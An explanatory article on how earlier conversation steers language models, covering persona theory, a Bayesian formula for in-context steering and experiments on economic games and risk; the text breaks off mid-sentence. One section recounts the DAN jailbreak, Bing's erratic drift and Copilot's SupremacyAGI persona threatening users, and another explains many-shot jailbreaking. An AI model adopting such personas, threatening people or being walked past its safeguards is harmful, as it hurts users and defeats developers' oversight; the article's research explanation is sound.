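# Steering language models through earlier conversation, and how reliable it is

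## What does it mean to steer a language model through earlier conversation?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text it reads before its next answer. You can change the context just by typing, while changing the weights requires more training.

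Context steering is the shifting of a model's later behaviour by what stands in its context, with the weights unchanged. A company does it on purpose when it opens every chat with instructions to be polite. It also happens by accident, when a document or a long argument earlier in the chat colours an answer about something else. (Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, pursues the same aim by other means.)

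The dictator game, a simple task from economics, makes a good test case. One player receives $100 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this choice to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The plain version told the model that it was a decision maker with another player as its partner, then asked for the amount to give away as a single whole number. Two other versions, identical except for one word, called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Because only that word changed, any difference between those two answers must come from it.

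### What the model reads

A language model in a chat window seems to remember what came before because it reads the conversation again each time it replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers from the company behind ChatGPT, describes every request as independent of the last. To get a second joke, a program has to send the first request and the first joke along with the new request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude, its family of models. Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, which saves the programmer some work, but the model still has to read the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for all of it as input.

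The model receives the conversation as a list of turns, each a message labeled as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model. The label doesn't prove who wrote the message. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the programmer writes a knock-knock joke by hand, including the assistant's "Who's there?" According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. A programmer can also write the beginning of the model's next answer. In one example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and gives three options, the programmer starts the assistant's turn with "The answer is (", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds the letter C.

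A system prompt, in which a developer tells the model how to behave, usually comes before the first turn. Zhang and colleagues put their "generous" and "selfish" instructions there, though a user could write the same sentence in an ordinary turn. The context also includes any documents and search results, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic puts the limit for its models at up to a million tokens, which its user tutorial, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

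The user types very little of the context that the model reads. When a conversation nears the context limit, the app has the model write a summary, which replaces the original. A note that the model saved in one conversation may be added to the context of a later one, before the user's first message. So the user can steer a model without knowing it, or can talk to one that somebody else has already steered.

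### Where the characters come from

In pre-training, the first of two main training phases, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model has no default personality. Given only a question about the capital of France, it may well respond with more questions, about Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the internet. If the question follows the label "User:" and the text breaks off after "Assistant:", the model answers it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives this example. Adding the labels is already a very basic form of context steering.

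A text predictor can play characters because it predicts better if it can work out who is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model can't continue that story well without representing what each of them knows and wants. The same goes for real authors. A writer for Understanding AI gave a base model 143 words of a colleague's new article, and the model correctly named the colleague, although it continued the article in a poor imitation of his style.

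Researchers call what the model infers in such cases a "persona," though they don't always use the word carefully. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict what that person will write. In steering experiments, researchers use the word more loosely, for any role, character or set of traits that the context gives the model to adopt.

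A language model learns from text by many different speakers and can continue a conversation as any of many speakers, depending on the text so far. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the model starts with a range of characters that would fit the conversation, and this range narrows as the dialogue goes on, which makes the model more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script. In the money task, the word "selfish" makes some continuations more likely and others less likely before the model has produced any number.

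The early assistants worked entirely this way. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which led a base model to be helpful in the fifteenth. Post-training puts that character into the model's weights. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank different answers and trained the model to give the kind they preferred. Marks and colleagues think this sort of post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned in pre-training. The right context can still bring out the others.

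Decent evidence supports this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across them. The activity varied most along a line from bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants and reviewers, and the models' ordinary Assistant behaviour fell near the consultants' extreme. The researchers could examine the base version of only one model, and it showed nearly the same pattern before post-training. They conclude that post-training leads a model to one region of this space of roles but "only loosely tethers" it there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that internal directions for character traits form early in pre-training and still work in the finished model.

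"Selection" may be too simple a word for this, though. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that further training models on third-person stories about human characters could pass the characters' habits to the Assistant. Some of these habits were arbitrary, such as mentioning crows or bees after an unrelated trigger, and it seems unlikely that the pre-training data already contained a persona that did this. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Context steering depends only on its more modest claims, that the model can play many characters and that post-training has made one of them the default.

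### Chatbots out of character

Language models have publicly departed from their default behavior several times. In December 2022, users found that ChatGPT would give them forbidden material if they first asked it to pretend to be DAN, short for "do anything now". OpenAI blocked the prompt, but users rewrote it, and DAN went through at least 13 versions in the following year.

Nobody assigned a role like that to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, but in February 2023 it went from cordial to mistrustful to declaring its love for Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, over a two-hour conversation (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's explanation, in *The new Bing & Edge*, was that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes answered in the tone people used with it. As a crude remedy, Microsoft limited conversations to six turns.

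A year later a user told Microsoft's Copilot, in passing, that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. Copilot played the role and threatened users who objected. Microsoft patched this within days. Since then developers have trained their models to resist large collections of such prompts, and according to Understanding AI, casual users now mostly fail to talk a chatbot into another persona, though experts still regularly succeed.

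### Five kinds of steering context

Five sorts of text can do the steering, and the money task will serve for an example of each:

1. An assigned role: "You are a miserly landlord."
2. A stated disposition: "You are generous."
3. Example answers in character: ten earlier divisions of money, all under the assistant's label, all giving the stranger nothing.
4. The model's own earlier output: an essay in praise of sharing that the model wrote a few turns ago.
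5. Incidental material: a sad story, or a long report on charity fraud, that nobody meant as an instruction.

A role implies many traits, most of which the model has to fill in, whereas a disposition names the trait directly. The model may not adopt either. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles, they had a second model sort the replies, because in some the model fully adopted the role, in others it showed a few of the role's traits while still identifying as an AI, and in others it ignored or refused the role. An experimenter who skips this check may draw conclusions about a character that the model never adopted.

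Example answers can steer a model without naming any trait. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context with up to 128 short exchanges. In each one, the user asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answered yes or no as, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. The first few examples changed the model's next answer only a little. With more examples, its answers shifted quickly towards the trait and then levelled off.

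The model's own output has the same assistant label as those invented examples, so the difference is where the text came from. That difference still matters in practice, because a model reads its own last answer without anyone planning it. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its later view of him moved towards the position it had argued.

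Steering is easiest to miss when the earlier material is incidental. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), GPT-4's self-reported anxiety rose after traumatic stories and fell after mindfulness exercises, though not back to its original level. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models political survey questions before and after the models read long texts by political and historical figures, without anyone arguing a case to them. The largest shift in stated positions was 27.2%, for Grok 4.

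Real conversations mix these kinds. Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing combined a tone, a growing number of the chatbot's own declarations and a lot of incidental talk. We can't tell afterwards which of these steered the chatbot, which is a good reason to run experiments that change a single word.

### Measuring a shift

Default behaviour is what the model does on the same task when nobody has given it a persona or a disposition. A chat model always has some context, and even the plain version of the money task calls the model "a decision maker". Lu and colleagues accounted for this by recording their models' default behaviour under four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt.

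The shift is the steered answer minus the default one, so it has a size and a direction, towards giving more or giving less. In the money task, the average share given away was 46.4% by default, 49.1% for the generous decision maker and 22.1% for the selfish one. The shift was therefore about 3 percentage points up for the generous decision maker and about 24 down for the selfish one. Someone who compared only the two steered versions would see a gap of 27 points and could easily attribute half of it to "generous".

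Results measured in points or dollars can't be compared directly across tasks, so researchers often report an effect size such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the spread within the groups. If generous answers averaged $50 and selfish ones $30, and answers in each group typically differed from the group's average by $10, d would be 2.

Values of d from models need careful interpretation because a model that gives almost the same number every time has almost no spread, so a difference of two dollars can yield an enormous d. Studies also use different formulas for d. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports that GPT-4 wrote more negative messages when instructed to mimic an anxious state than when instructed to mimic a non-anxious one, with a d of 1.58. This d is the difference divided by the spread of the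 paired differences, not by the spread within each group.

### Three questions that get run together

Did the context change the choice? This is the easy one. Change one word, keep the rest, run the task often enough and compare.

A large shift in one experiment doesn't show that context changes a model's choice reliably. Zhang and colleagues tried eight variations on their prompts, with other sums of money and with "prosocial" or "egoistic" as the adjective, and the direction of the shift stayed the same in all of them. This suggests that the direction doesn't depend on the exact wording, but not that it would hold in other models or at the fortieth turn of a conversation. The size of the shift also depends on whether the choice is measured by what the model says or by what it does. In tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 shifted by 54.7% in its statements and 40.6% in its actions after debates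 with another model. Claude 4 Sonnet shifted less in its statements (24.9%) than in its actions (40.0%).

To test whether the change resembles a human one, an experimenter has to give people the same push that the model got and compare how far each moves from their own starting point. The size of the change matters as well as its direction, since a model might always move in the same direction as people but three times as far. In the money task, the selfish version of the model gave away 22.1%, which is closer than the default version to the average of about 28% that people give in dictator games. That similarity doesn't show whether people would react to the same push as the model did.

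## Why do earlier turns change later answers?

As examples written in character are added to a conversation, they steer the model slowly at first and then quickly. The best-developed explanation of this pattern treats the context as evidence about which character is speaking.

The ten earlier divisions of money all left the stranger with nothing, a record that a miser could easily produce but a generous character almost never would. A program that predicts the next line should therefore predict that the stranger gets nothing again, even though nobody told it to be mean.

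There is a mathematical reason to expect this of language models. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. The predictor with the lowest possible penalty considers every process that could have produced the text so far, weights each one by how common it is and how well it fits the text, and averages their predictions. This predictor is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, assume that ideal training would produce it, within some approximation error. Real training may fall well short, so this argument is a reason to look for Bayesian behaviour in language models but doesn't prove that they have it.

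Text is weaker evidence about its writer when something else, such as a request, could explain it. Marks and colleagues give an example from training. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm people, but this didn't happen when the requests in the training data openly asked for insecure code. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably careless or malicious, but a request gives an innocent explanation. If the same holds within a conversation, ten stingy divisions should steer a model less when the user asked for stinginess each time.

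### Odds and log-odds

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds that a speaker is a miser are 1 to 4, and a miser is eight times as likely as anyone else to leave the stranger nothing. If the speaker does this once, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the speaker does it again, they rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

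The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, turns these multiplications into additions. Every stingy division now adds the same amount, about 2.1. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean less than an even chance. To get from log-odds x back to a probability p, you apply the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Going from −4 to −2 raises the probability from 2% to 12%, and going from −2 to 0 raises it to 50%. Both steps represent equally strong evidence, but the second raises the probability nearly four times as much.

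### Adding up the evidence

In a paper revised in March 2026, Bigelow and colleagues turn this into a formula for steering. They allow only two possibilities, the target persona and everything else. They call the probability of the persona the model's "belief" and measure it by the probability the model assigns to the answer the persona would give.

The first part of the formula, b, is the log-odds before the model has seen any examples. For a persona that post-training has suppressed, b is well below zero.

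The second part is the evidence from N examples in character. Each example fits the persona, and Bigelow and colleagues assume that the alternative loses a fixed amount of credibility with each answer it fails to fit. On that assumption alone, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, and the hundredth example would count as much as the first. But language models' predictions improve quickly over the first examples and then ever more slowly. Earlier work had found that the remaining error on the nth example shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. Adding up those errors over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so they let the evidence grow at that rate too, as γN^(1−α). The constant γ sets how much the examples count overall. When α is zero, every example counts equally, and the closer α is to one, the less the later examples add.

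This discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. A perfect reasoner with the same assumptions would count every example in full. The researchers added the discount because models had shown it in earlier experiments, so the formula is partly theoretical and partly fitted to data.

The third part covers activation steering, which changes a network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. To find a direction for a persona, the researchers ran questions with the persona's answer and with the opposite answer, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference between the two averages. They then multiplied this difference by a strength m and added it to the activations at one layer as the model ran. If the network represents the persona along a straight line, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes, adding it changes the log-odds by a·m regardless of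 the text, where the constant a converts steering strength into log-odds. In Bayesian terms, activation steering changes the model's starting belief, while examples add evidence to it.

Put together, the formula is:

log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

As an invented example, let b be −4, γ be 1 and α be 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples in character (N) | Log-odds | Chance of an in-character answer | The same with a·m = 1 |
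|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 99% |

The crossover point is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Without activation steering, the examples must overcome a deficit of 4, which takes 16 examples (4²). Steering with a strength of 1 reduces the deficit to 3, which takes 9 examples (3²).

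### Slow, then sudden

In this example, doubling the number of examples from one to two adds about 2 percentage points. Doubling it from 8 to 16 adds 26, and doubling it again to 32 adds another 34. On a graph where each step along the axis is a doubling, the behaviour changes little at first and then sharply. The change is more gradual on a graph where each step adds one example, and how abrupt it looks depends on b, γ and α.

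If a model shows the persona in 12% of answers after four examples, the formula places it a dozen examples from the crossover, but a developer could easily conclude that the model resists the persona. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long context with examples of an assistant misbehaving until the model does the same. A safety test that stops at a few examples would miss the danger. If the model's own in-character answers count as further examples, a conversation could also approach the crossover without anyone writing more.

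The same arithmetic makes experiments harder to compare. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 3 percentage points when there are no examples, 23 at the crossover and about 1 after 64 examples. So a persona or adjective that has no visible effect on a choice may be a weak influence, or a fairly strong one acting on a model whose answer was already nearly certain.

### How well the formula fits

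To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was yes to half the questions in each set and no to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B with 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, at 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the model's answers over 100 random selections of examples. They then estimated the formula's four parameters (a, b, γ and α) from these averages, separately for each persona. To test the formula, they held out the results for about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the held-out results.

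The predictions correlated with the hidden results at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, where 1 would be perfect. The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Two other small models had similar overall correlations, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, although the crossover predictions for Qwen were a little worse, at 0.91. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also reached 0.98, and it took up the personas after only a few examples.

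The formula did less well, at 0.87, on traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science. It did well, at 0.96, on a task unrelated to personas, in which the model had to learn a new labeling scheme from examples that gave financial news the wrong sentiment labels.

These results are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but the test was easier than it might seem. The researchers fitted the parameters separately for each persona and held out a band of steering strengths, never a whole persona. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill gaps in a set of measurements, but not that anyone could predict the crossover for a new persona without first measuring how a model responds to it. Many of the 725 averages also lie on the plateau near 100%, where almost any rising curve would fit.

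The formula also describes averages, so a single conversation may fall far from the curve, depending on its examples. The models are old and mostly small. Even the 70B model dates from 2024, and its faster response suggests that crossover points from small models won't carry over to current ones.

Activation steering usually worked at only one layer or a few. At high strengths the relationship broke down, and the answers drifted towards 50/50 even when the context was full of in-character examples. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The researchers suggest that this model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method may have produced a poor steering vector, or that the model may not represent the concept at all.

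The two-way choice between a persona and everything else is also a simplification, because steering towards one trait can change related traits, and a formula with only one alternative can't represent that. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked several emotions at once as models read stories, and found that steering towards sadness also changed the model's belief in anger.

### Signs of belief inside the network

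A curve can fit a model's behaviour even if nothing like updating on evidence happens inside the network. Several groups have looked for such updating directly.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells (2026) gave six open models sequences of symbols from artificial processes called hidden Markov models. These processes emit symbols as they move between hidden states, so an observer can only keep a running estimate of the current state. Because the processes are artificial, the ideal estimate is known exactly. Simple linear probes recovered this estimate from the language models' activations, at best accounting for 83% to 99% of its variation, depending on the model and the process. Altering that part of the activations changed the models' predictions in the expected way, so the models were using this information.

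Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, applied a similar idea to personas. They took three personas from the collection of statements Bigelow and colleagues had used, and worked out an internal direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B. They then filled the context with statements from one persona and expressed the model's activations as a mixture of the three directions. With no statements, each persona had a weight of one third. After 128 statements, the weight on the right persona had risen to 0.95 and the other two had fallen to almost zero. A Bayesian belief would move the same way, here among three options rather than two. But nobody knows what the ideal weights would have been partway through, such as after ten statements, and the researchers didn't change the weights in this model to see whether its answers would change.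 They did so only in small networks they had trained on artificial data, where the predictions changed accordingly.

Yan and colleagues trained some of those small networks on only a few tasks and others on many. The networks trained on few tasks treated every new sequence as a blend of the tasks they knew. With enough variety in training, a network could also learn an unfamiliar task from the context, and it did this in a separate part of its activations, almost at right angles to the part that held the familiar tasks. If large language models work similarly, a context that describes a new character may not steer the model by selecting among characters it already knows.

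The internal shift is present before the model starts its answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. How far the activations lie along one of these directions at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show that trait. A developer could in principle use this to detect that a model has been steered before it replies.

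A prompt and an added vector can have similar results without working the same way. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write answers under a prompt that called for flattery, then ran the same answers through the model without that prompt. The difference in activations at each token shows the prompt's effect there. The effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary activation steering applies the same strength at every token. The researchers also built a version that varied the strength from token to token, and it beat constant steering on three benchmarks. Bigelow and colleagues measured one-word answers, yes or no, so their data could hardly have shown this difference. Over a long answer, the term a·m at best summarizes what a prompt would do.

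### Repetition and distance

The formula includes the number of examples but not their position, so four examples from the beginning of a conversation count the same as four from a moment ago. This made no difference in the experiments behind the formula, because the examples came immediately before the question. In an ordinary conversation, other material comes between the examples and the question.

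A study of repetition priming suggests that this matters, at least for post-trained models. Psychologists have long known that people respond faster to a word they have recently seen, which is called repetition priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested for this effect in seven base models and eight post-trained ones. The models classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items between appearances, and the earlier answers stayed in the context.

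In the base version of Llama 3, the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one rose by 6.9 between the first and fourth appearance, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand. In the post-trained version, they rose by only 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about eight. As the gap grew, none of the seven base models lost a significant part of the gain, but five of the eight post-trained models did. In two of them, repeating a word made the right answer less likely on average. The same split between base and post-trained models appeared in a second task, sentence completion.

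The effect also depended on different things in the two kinds of model. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots and left the nouns in place, the base models kept about 15% of the benefit. Seven of the eight post-trained models did worse on a repeated word than on its first appearance. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When Ren and Wang switched off the ten most involved in looking back at the earlier word, the gain in the Llama 3 base model fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while the gain in the post-trained version hardly changed. After post-training, models still seem to look back at the earlier word, but doing so affects their answers less.

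In a matching experiment with 40 volunteers, the benefit of repetition faded with distance, as in the post-trained models, but repetition never made the volunteers perform worse.

Some of the base models' gain probably has little to do with the repeated word. The context was empty when a noun first appeared, but by its second appearance the model had also seen other nouns with their answers and had learned how the task works. In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers swapped the answer labels partway through, and the Llama 3 base model had an advantage of only 1.0 on nouns it had seen before over new ones. Classifying nouns is also very different from playing a narcissist. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that an example keeps its full weight as a conversation continues, and the formula would need another term to account for any loss.

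### One sentence or many examples

The word "selfish" in a system prompt halved the amount that Llama-3.1-8B gave away, without any examples. The formula has no separate term for a sentence like that, so its effect can only go into b, the starting belief. With the invented values from before, a sentence that raised b from −4 to −1 would have the same effect as nine examples, and one real example would then bring the model to the crossover.

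A sentence might be worth that much because describing the speaker as a psychopath rules out nearly everybody else at once, whereas many sorts of people would answer yes to one statement about getting ahead in life. The formula gives no way to calculate the rise in b from the wording, so someone has to add the sentence and measure what happens.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a description should be worth in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A model sees some noisy numbers and has to guess the next one, so it must estimate a hidden average. The numbers typically differ from that average by 60. The prompt may also include a sentence about where the average probably lies, and the researchers measure its value as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error equally. Precision is inversely proportional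 to the square of the spread, so a sentence that places the average to within about 30 is worth roughly (60/30)², or 4, examples. A sentence that places it to within about 10 is worth roughly 36.

The sentence loses most of this value if it might be about the wrong task. In a related task with five unknown quantities, an ideal predictor would treat a very specific description as worth about 106 examples if the description was certain to be about the right task. With a 10% chance that it was about another task, its value fell to 4.7 examples, and making it more specific hardly helped. Examples could restore the value, because they let the predictor check whether the description fits. After 100 examples, the doubtful description was worth another 83 examples.

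Language models came close to the ideal only when they could reason, that is, write out intermediate steps before answering. Given the sentence worth about 36 examples, none of the five models that Nguyen and colleagues ran without reasoning got even a third of its value. They relied too heavily on the examples. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B got essentially all of it. When the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the sentence was wrong, Opus and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning also discounted it about as much as they should have. So how much a sentence outweighs earlier examples may depend on whether the model reasons before it answers, which Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't account for either.

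These prompts gave numbers for how precise and how trustworthy the sentence was. "You are generous" includes no such numbers, so a model has to infer them from the wording. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how well models do that.

Following an instruction and inferring a character from examples may also be partly different processes. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either a short instruction or worked examples. For each method, they identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the right answer. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3B models and only 4 in the 8B models. The internal signal they extracted from instructions also worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, which fits the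 idea that models learn to use examples before they learn to follow instructions.

If a sentence works mainly as a command, its strength should depend on how post-training taught the model to obey, and the sentence would hardly count as evidence about a character. But activity in the shared heads grew more alike in the later layers, however the researchers presented the task. Marks and colleagues also report that system prompts and examples in the context can shift the same persona vectors. For personas, then, the two routes may start separately and converge before the model answers.

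## How far does a stated disposition move a model's choices?

Researchers have measured how stated dispositions affect a model's choices about gifts, shared funds, gambles and everyday dilemmas. Some choices move by tens of percentage points and others hardly move, sometimes within the same model.

### Dividing money

In the money task, "selfish" halved what Llama-3.1-8B gave away, while "generous" added only 3 percentage points. The most likely reason is that the model already gave away almost half by default, and it seems to treat an equal split as generous. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a steering vector, which they built from the difference in activations between the two prompts and added while the model answered the plain prompt. Even at three times the normal strength, the generous direction moved gifts towards an equal split.

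They built the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts and did so consistently across rewordings. These were 0.024% of all the features, and most were in the model's middle layers. Some made words like "zero" and "minimal" more likely, while others did the same for "split" and "equal". Another group made emotional words more likely, about 90% of them negative, such as "hate" and "sad".

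The researchers then ran the generous prompt with some features set to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing 328 features in this way, all relatively active on reasoning problems, lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, about the same as changing a random selection. Features for strategy also had a considerable effect, while those for feeling had almost none. So "selfish" seems to affect how the model works out the split more than it affects anything like the model's mood.

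The effect also carries over to other games, at least when researchers produce it with the vector. In a trust game, a player sends money that is tripled, and the partner may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money by default, 43.2% with the generous vector and 2.8% with the selfish one. The vector worked in the expected direction in a public goods game, in an ultimatum game (where the other player can reject the split) and in money tasks where the gift shrank to a quarter or grew fourfold. The vector barely changed the answers to three trick arithmetic questions, so it doesn't simply push numbers up or down.

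Zhang and colleagues tried the words "generous" and "selfish" only in the original game. The words would probably carry over too, since the vector did and the games evidently share some internal machinery, but the trust game figures measure the effect of the vector, not of a prompt.

### Shared funds

If "generous" did little because the default was already high, a similar prompt should do more where the default is low, as in a public goods game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had four copies of GPT-4o mini play this game with $20 each. Each player privately chooses how much money to put into a pool, the pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with $32. But a player gets back only 40 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a purely selfish player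 contributes nothing.

The prompts in this experiment told two of the players that they had just read the phrases "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other". They told the other two that they had just read phrases about profit, such as "making a deal". No prompt described anyone as generous. Over ten games, the players given the unity phrases contributed about 65% of their money, and those given the profit phrases about 30%.

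This experiment had no version without phrases, but in a separate set of five games with the same stakes, players without phrases contributed about 35%. If that is a fair baseline, the unity phrases raised contributions by 30 percentage points and the profit phrases lowered them by 5, the reverse of the pattern in the money task. The comparison is rough, and the order of play may also have had an effect, because the players with unity phrases always went first.

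The phrases come from a 2013 experiment in which 75 people played a different sharing game and the unity phrases made them more generous. The model moved in the same direction, but there is no human figure for the size of the effect in this game. There are human figures for the effect of the game's name. People contributed 60% on average when told they were playing the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when told it was the "Taxation Game". GPT-4o mini contributed more than people did under the first name and less under the second.

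Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether such effects fade, using the two names but not the phrases. Over five rounds, average contributions fell from 75% to 55% in the Teamwork condition and rose from 30% to 45% in the Taxation condition, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 10.

They take this as a match with human behaviour, because priming fades in human experiments on price competition. I am more cautious about that match, because people's contributions in repeated public goods games usually fall towards zero, whereas the Taxation players' contributions rose.

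Growing wealth may explain part of that rise. Players carried their winnings into the next round and contributed around half their money on average, so their money would have roughly tripled by the fifth round. In other games in the same paper, players with $20 contributed 39% and players with $80 contributed 63%. The two groups also played in the same games and heard the results after each round, so they may have adjusted to each other.

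### Personality and gambling

Unity and profit are obviously relevant to a shared fund, but a broad personality trait has a much looser connection to a gamble, which the model has to infer. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) tested this connection in GPT-4o, now an old model. The system prompt told it to answer according to a string of adjectives, such as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" for low conscientiousness. The prompts varied each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) over several levels of intensity.

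GPT-4o then read a gamble and named the smallest sure sum it would accept instead. From many such answers, the researchers estimated a number α, which describes how the value of a gain grows with its size: a gain of x dollars has a value of x^α. For a 50% chance of $100, and leaving aside any distortion of the probabilities, the sure sum is

c = 100 × 0.5^(1/α)

When α is 1, this gives $50, the average payout, so the player is neutral towards risk. When α is 0.7, the player is cautious and would settle for $37. When α is 1.3, it gives $59, so the player would turn down $55 to gamble.

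Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o was almost exactly neutral. Openness had the clearest effect. Its level correlated with α at 0.63, so more open personas took more risk with gains, as more open people tend to. Extraversion had a weaker effect in the same direction (0.28), and the other three traits had no significant effect on α.

The personality prompts made GPT-4o more or less cautious, but none pushed α above 1, so it never sought risk when it stood to gain. None made it avoid risk when it stood to lose, either. A researcher who wanted a bold investor for a simulated market would have got one that was less cautious but still avoided risk when it stood to gain.

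The link between the trait and risk-taking also depended on the model. In the older GPT-4 Turbo, higher openness went with less risk-taking overall. The model roughly followed the human pattern within the low levels of openness and within the high levels, but not across the point where the adjectives changed from ones like "socially conservative" to their opposites. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have handled "slightly" and "extremely" well enough, but without placing the opposite adjectives on a single scale.

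Even in people, the Big Five traits predict specific behaviour poorly. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives about 0.20 as the usual upper limit on the correlation, and its experiments therefore also use prompts that name the disposition directly, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". One prompt in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) goes further, telling the model that it accepts "smaller gains to avoid the possibility of loss", which is close to telling it which option to pick. If the model then picks the safe option, it has followed an instruction, and its choice reveals little about how it connects a trait with behaviour.

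### Thirty-two values, from −2 to +2

Each of these experiments covers one or two models and a single kind of choice. The broadest comparison is in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), where Kim, Hyeon and colleagues tried to steer ten models towards and away from 32 values. Twelve of the values, such as benevolence and hedonism, come from Schwartz's theory of basic values, six from moral foundations theory, and seven from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. The other seven are kinds of human rights.

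The prompt described the model as a person who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). The model then answered 500 questions, such as whether it would give a large sum to charity if that meant going without a luxury it had been saving for.

Scoring the answers was the hard part. When Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly a text supported a value, the models disagreed even about whether it supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. Models are more consistent when they compare texts, so the researchers built the scale from comparisons. For each value, they collected up to 10,000 short texts and had models judge, pair by pair, which one supported it more. They gave every text a strength θ, chosen so that the probability of text A beating text B is

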